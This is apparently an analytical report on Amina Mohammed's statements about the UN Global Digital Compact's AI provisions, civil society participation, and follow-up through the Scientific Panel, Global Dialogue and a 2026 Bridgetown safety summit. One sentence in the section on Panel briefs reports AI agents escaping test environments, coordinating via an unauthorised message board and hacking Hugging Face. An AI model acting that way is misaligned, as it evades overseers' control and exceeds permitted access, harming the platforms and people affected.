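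Governments became more ambitious on one point that Mohammed had raised. In Rev. 2 the co-facilitators added a commitment to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems (53), and governments kept it (55). Neither the zero draft nor Rev. 1 included this among its AI commitments, although both contained general principles on accountability.

The passage on concentrations of technological capacity and market power first appeared in Rev. 1, eight days after Mohammed warned ECOSOC against leaving all the benefits with those "already way ahead". That timing is not evidence that she caused the change. Governments had given their views at the first reading, before she spoke, and developing countries already knew that technology and market power were concentrated elsewhere. The same revision also dropped the six-monthly reports, and reasoning from timing alone would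 make her responsible for that too.

### "Nearly 80 per cent of the SDGs"

Mohammed told the September meeting that, according to recent studies, AI could help accelerate "nearly 80 per cent of the SDGs". She did not name the studies, but the most likely source is *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), which reported a figure of 79 per cent.

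The researchers counted targets rather than goals. They found evidence that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets under the 17 SDGs (79 per cent) and hinder 59 (35 per cent). Mohammed left out the second result. The two counts add up to 193, which is 24 more than the number of targets, so AI could both help and hinder at least 24 of them. One is target 1.1, on extreme poverty. AI can find poor areas in satellite images, but it may also increase inequality by raising the qualifications that employers demand.

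The ten authors acted as the expert panel. They looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each target, and accepted a single study as enough. A reviewer who had not taken part in the first analysis then checked the result, and they discussed it until they agreed. A target therefore counted as "helped" whether AI might transform it or make only a slight difference. Like UNDP's 70 per cent figure for digital technology, the 79 per cent figure does not measure speed, although the word "accelerate" suggests that it does.

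Vinuesa and colleagues also adjusted the counts for the quality of the evidence. They gave a weight of 1 to rigorous studies with widely applicable results, 0.75 to data-based studies with narrower application, 0.5 to anecdotal work and 0.25 to theory or speculation, and used the strongest study for each target. The share of targets helped fell from 79 to 71 per cent, and the share hindered from 35 to 23 per cent. If the adjusted shares are simple sums of the weights, the average weight was about 0.9 for benefits (71 ÷ 79) and 0.66 for harms (23 ÷ 35), so the evidence of harm was weaker on average. But they cautioned that AI researchers and companies have an interest in publishing favourable results, and that harms may take longer to study.

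The totals also depend on which studies the authors found. A 2019 preprint with the same title gave counts of 128 targets helped and 58 hindered. The research was also hardly "recent" by September 2024, since it predated ChatGPT and the other chatbots that had made AI a subject for summits.

Evidence about what people use AI for is less encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, a 2026 review, found that 44 per cent of the uses were directly linked to the goal on industry and innovation and 27 per cent to the goal on health. None were directly linked to the goals on poverty, gender equality or clean water. The co-facilitators had warned in the zero draft and Rev. 1 that AI's potential for the SDGs "will not be realized automatically". They dropped that sentence in Rev. 2, and it is not in the Compact.

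The 2020 study supports Mohammed's argument about concentration more strongly than it supports her percentage. It found only a handful of examples of AI applied to SDG problems in countries without strong AI research. It warned that systems designed for technologically advanced settings could make problems worse in poorer ones, and urged funders to pay for systems developed with a close understanding of the places that would use them.

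## Cooperation beyond governments and follow-up after adoption

In her Global Gateway speech of September 2023, Mohammed said that companies, academics and civil society would all "engage on the development" of the Compact, but that it would be "negotiated by governments". A year later, on the evening before the vote, she told civil society groups that they had shaped the outcome. That claim about their influence is harder to support than her earlier description of the procedure, which was correct.

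Between the two, on 9 May 2024, she sent a video message to the UN Civil Society Conference in Nairobi, for which more than 3,600 people from 2,750 organisations had registered. Capital Ethiopia's *First United Nations civil society forum held in Africa*, a reprint of the UN's report, quotes her praise for civil society's "strong voice", "despite rising threats and shrinking space". According to a longer summary, The Youth Cafe's *United Nations Deputy Secretary-General declares 2024 UN Civil Society Conference* (2024), she urged groups to approach governments in New York and in national capitals. This was practical advice, since an organisation needs a government to propose any change it wants in a UN text. Neither account reports her mentioning the Compact or AI, although the Assembly's President, Dennis Francis, named the Compact in his own message.

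### The speech of 21 September 2024

Mohammed spoke at the closing ceremony of the Action Days, two days of public events at UN headquarters before the summit. Earlier that day she had called the event "a platform for brilliant minds" (UN Geneva, 2024), including academics with new proposals. Digital Watch's *Saturday Closing Ceremony* (2024) contains a transcript of her closing speech.

She began by saying that the two days had shown the power of "inclusive and networked multilateralism", Guterres's phrase for a UN that works with many kinds of organisation as well as governments. She spent most of the first half summarising other people's sessions, which covered young people on the Friday and tax, debt, climate finance, peace and technology on the Saturday. She mentioned AI once, alongside satellite internet and blockchain, as a technology that was advancing the SDGs. She added that much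 work remained on the digital divide, and referred to the stories that women and girls from Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America had told about using digital technology.

Mohammed promised her listeners that "we will carry your insights and ideas forward into the summit". The promise came too late to affect the Compact's wording, because the co-facilitators had handed over their text on 6 September and the Assembly was due to adopt it the day after she spoke.

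She then said that over the preceding four years, civil society networks had "all been mobilized, heard, and have shaped the outcome" of the summit. She named among them the Major Groups and other Stakeholders, the coalitions through which outside organisations take part in UN work on the SDGs. She said her listeners and the people they represented had "participated every step of the process in different formats" and had pushed for ambition in the Pact, the Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations. Over the two days, more than 8,000 people had come into UN headquarters. The UN had hosted over 60 events there, and organisers had held another 100 across New York and 30 in other parts of the world. These figures show interest in the summit but do not measure influence on the Compact.

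"The day after is where it counts", she said, and she ended by asking the audience to keep up their "engagement, and pressure to implement the new texts and hold us to account". She did not say whether "us" meant the UN's leadership or its member states, which had made the commitments. She also wanted more dialogue between political leaders and civil society, and between generations, which she thought would help restore trust in international institutions. She did not mention companies, except perhaps among the "other actors" with whom she said civil society had worked.

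The transcript is machine-generated and contains obvious errors, such as "Miyamoto Barbados" for Mia Mottley of Barbados. *Summit of the Future / Action Day 2 Closing* (2024), from UNifeed, the UN's video service for broadcasters, quotes three passages of the speech from footage. They match the transcript except that UNifeed has "network" for "networked" and "could" for "can". The transcript therefore looks reliable in general, but it is the only evidence for the claim about shaping the outcome, the attendance figures and "hold us to account", which are not in the passages UNifeed quotes.

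### How outside groups took part

Outside groups had more opportunity to comment in writing than to speak. By April 2024 the co-facilitators had received over 550 written contributions on behalf of more than 6,000 entities, according to Eneström and Milambo's (2024) invitation to a virtual meeting on the zero draft. The meeting on 24 April was to last ninety minutes. Coalitions had priority and could speak for three minutes each, so there was time for at most thirty of them. A single organisation or company got two minutes if time remained. Milambo and Eneström (2024) invited governments "to observe" but did not require them to attend.

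Only governments took part in the negotiations. According to the United Nations letter, governments had two full days in a conference room for the June reading, while everyone else was offered an online presentation of the next draft. Contact with stakeholders continued late into the summer. *ICANN Voices Support for an Open, Global, and Interoperable Internet* (Trepykhalin, 2024) reported that ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, spoke at a stakeholder session on 22 August, five days before the date of Rev. 4. The phrase "every step of the process" is accurate only if listening to a presentation counts as taking part in a negotiation.

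Civil society groups had complained early on about their limited chance to speak. APC's *Civil Society Participation in the United Nations Global Digital Compact Process* (2023) is a letter from 35 organisations to the co-facilitators, who had just cut the thematic sessions from six hours to three. Civil society representatives had usually spoken near the end, often after four hours, so the cut mainly affected them. At the session on human rights online, some groups with confirmed speaking slots never spoke. The signatories asked for clear criteria for choosing speakers, time reserved for civil society, and publication of written statements in one place.

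The co-facilitators did not address these complaints in their later letters, which mostly thanked participants, but they did change some of their practices. In 2024 outside groups had their own consultation days, the rule giving priority to coalitions was public, and the written contributions were on a UN website. The separate days solved the problem of speaking last, but they also meant that governments that had sat through mixed sessions in 2023, if only to wait for their own turn, could now stay away.

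Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had described a "tripartite" model of governments, companies and civil society. According to CircleID's *UN Global Digital Compact Faces Criticism for Overlooking Technical Experts* (2023), ICANN and two of the bodies that distribute internet addresses objected that this treated the technical community as part of civil society. The zero draft listed the technical community separately, which met their objection at least formally.

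In July 2024, nearly 40 engineers wrote to Guterres and Gill in *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024) that people outside government had "only weak ways to participate". They feared that the Compact would be largely the work of governments and might lead to more centralised control of the internet. Their *Press Release* (2024) named Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, among the signatories. In a statement that APC published, the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, welcomed the engineers' involvement but thought it wrong to read the proposals as a government takeover. Some critics therefore wanted the UN to do less about the internet, while others wanted it to do more and to consult them properly.

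One case suggests that some of this may have changed the text, which would support Mohammed's claim. In April 2024, Global Partners Digital regretted in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) that the draft contained nothing on concentrated power and market dominance. The co-facilitators added a passage on both in Rev. 1 a month later. The organisation also asked for an inclusive review, and governments promised one in the final text. Others wanted the same things, so the match does not prove influence, but a specific written request made before the revision is better evidence of it than anything in Mohammed's speeches. The organisation also advised against pre-empting the Advisory Body's work, but the co-facilitators kept the Scientific Panel in every later draft.

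Several groups disputed that governments had listened. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation that had signed the 2023 letter, supported putting the Compact into practice but wrote in *Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future* that the process "did not meaningfully engage with" diverse civil society views. In *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, Gaballa (2024) wrote for the Internet Society that governments had negotiated the Compact "with limited input from other stakeholders". According to MGoS (2024), even Oli Henman, a co-chair of the Major Groups whom Mohammed credited by name, raised concerns on the day of her speech about barriers to accreditation.

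"Mobilized" and "heard" are therefore fair descriptions. "Shaped" is fair for some passages, though Mohammed was speaking about three texts at once, and groups may have had more influence on the other two. Guterres made at least as strong a claim in July 2026, when he credited civil society with "persuading Member States to approve the Pact". But at the same event, recorded in the United Nations' *We the Peoples* (2026), he called for a move "from participation to partnerships and from consultation to creation". Carol Osero-Agengo, a Kenyan human rights lawyer on the panel, responded that African groups had already done a lot of participating.

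### The Panel, the Dialogue and the money

Mohammed was less prominent in the follow-up on AI than Guterres, who made the main announcements. In September 2025 she closed a summit on the world economy that governments had called for in the Pact, but it followed up on the Pact's economic commitments, not on the Compact. She recalled the adoption of the SDGs ten years earlier and said, in UNSDG's *Unity and Resolve for the Pact of the Future*, that nobody could have predicted the challenges since.

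The General Assembly fixed two of the weaknesses in the Compact's AI section when it set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. It restored the regular reports and meetings that negotiators had removed a year earlier. The Panel would present annual reports to the Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*. Global Partners Digital had preferred annual reports to the six-monthly ones in the zero draft because they would allow more time for detailed analysis.

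The Panel published its first report shortly before the Geneva meeting. One of its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from increasingly capable AI, whether caused by the AI itself or by malicious users. The other, the journalist Maria Ressa, was more worried about lies that spread through social media. Both spoke to UN News for Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

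The Panel has also published shorter briefs between its annual reports. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), one brief in September 2026 described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments that July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such briefs partly serve the purpose of the early warnings that governments had dropped from the Compact, although this one came about two months after the event.

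The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers had invited companies, academics, engineers and civil society to help choose its themes, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In his opening speech, Guterres called for worldwide controls on AI and an agreement "worthy of global trust", as allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported. He also raised the military use of civilian AI chips, which is outside the Compact's commitments.

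He later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can hardly be literally true, since the whole General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. He probably meant smaller meetings, such as the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. Even so, it is a good result for a forum meant to include everyone. The meeting's written result was a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. Interoperability was one of its main themes, almost two years after Mohammed had presented the Compact as a collective effort to agree on standards for it.

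Progress on funding has been slower. In September 2024, Mohammed listed a capacity network and a global fund among the Advisory Body's proposals. Schoemaker (2026) reports in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that two years later the network had nominated centres in more than twenty countries and Guterres had proposed a fund of $3 billion. That is thirty times the target in the zero draft, or about $23 million for each member of the Group of 77. In late November 2026, the fund was still a proposal.

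### The review in 2027

The Compact provides for a high-level review during the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The review is to have "the input and meaningful participation of all stakeholders", according to the text Schoemaker quotes. It is the most obvious occasion for outside groups to do what Mohammed asked of them. Governments left the details to co-facilitators whom the Assembly's President will appoint, so two ambassadors may again decide who speaks and for how long.

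The scope of the review is still undecided. Schoemaker, who works on digital technology at the UN's university, wants it to be broad. Since 2024, groups of countries have set up their own arrangements, including the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 members, and Pax Silica, a US-led effort on the AI supply chain. Each chooses its members, and countries outside have no say. A broad review could examine these arrangements in a forum where every country has a seat. He thinks a review limited to the Compact's own paragraphs would be accurate but irrelevant. He also points out that a seat is of little use to a ministry without the staff to form a position or the budget to send anyone.

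A narrow review has some merit. Holding governments to account requires going through the text paragraph by paragraph and checking whether they kept each promise. In a broad review, a government with a poor record on its own promises could spend its time on the faults of other organisations. It would probably be best to do the stocktaking first and the wider discussion afterwards, if there is time for both.

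A broad review would also meet opposition. Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, told a Security Council meeting on advanced AI in September 2026 that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. A review of every existing arrangement against one set of expectations is close to what he warned against. The United States cannot veto General Assembly decisions, but a review would be much less useful in practice without the country that has most of the leading AI companies.

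### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown, Guterres went beyond the Compact by calling on governments to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise apply it. He said existing protections were fragmented and governments were too often "playing catch-up".

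By asking for a common foundation for AI safety in 2026, Guterres implicitly acknowledged that governments had not agreed on one in the 2024 Compact. The Compact gave the UN a panel to assess AI and a meeting to discuss it, but it did not require companies to let anyone test their models before release. Even so, governments would find it harder to negotiate a common foundation without the shared evidence and regular meeting that the Compact provides. The day before the summit, the Panel published a brief on capacity-building that supported having countries test AI systems in their own languages. Mohammed had made a related request for locally generated data in May 2024.

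Guterres also said power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", much as Mohammed had warned in September 2024 about "a handful of powerful companies". Mottley, his host, had spoken after Mohammed at the closing of the Action Days, where she said regulation could make AI a force for good. In Bridgetown she said "the horse has already bolted from the stables". She wanted small countries to buy an AI company's models only on the condition that they could cut them off in an emergency.

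Governments have not yet agreed to start the talks. They took almost two years to negotiate the non-binding Compact after appointing its first co-facilitators. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments.
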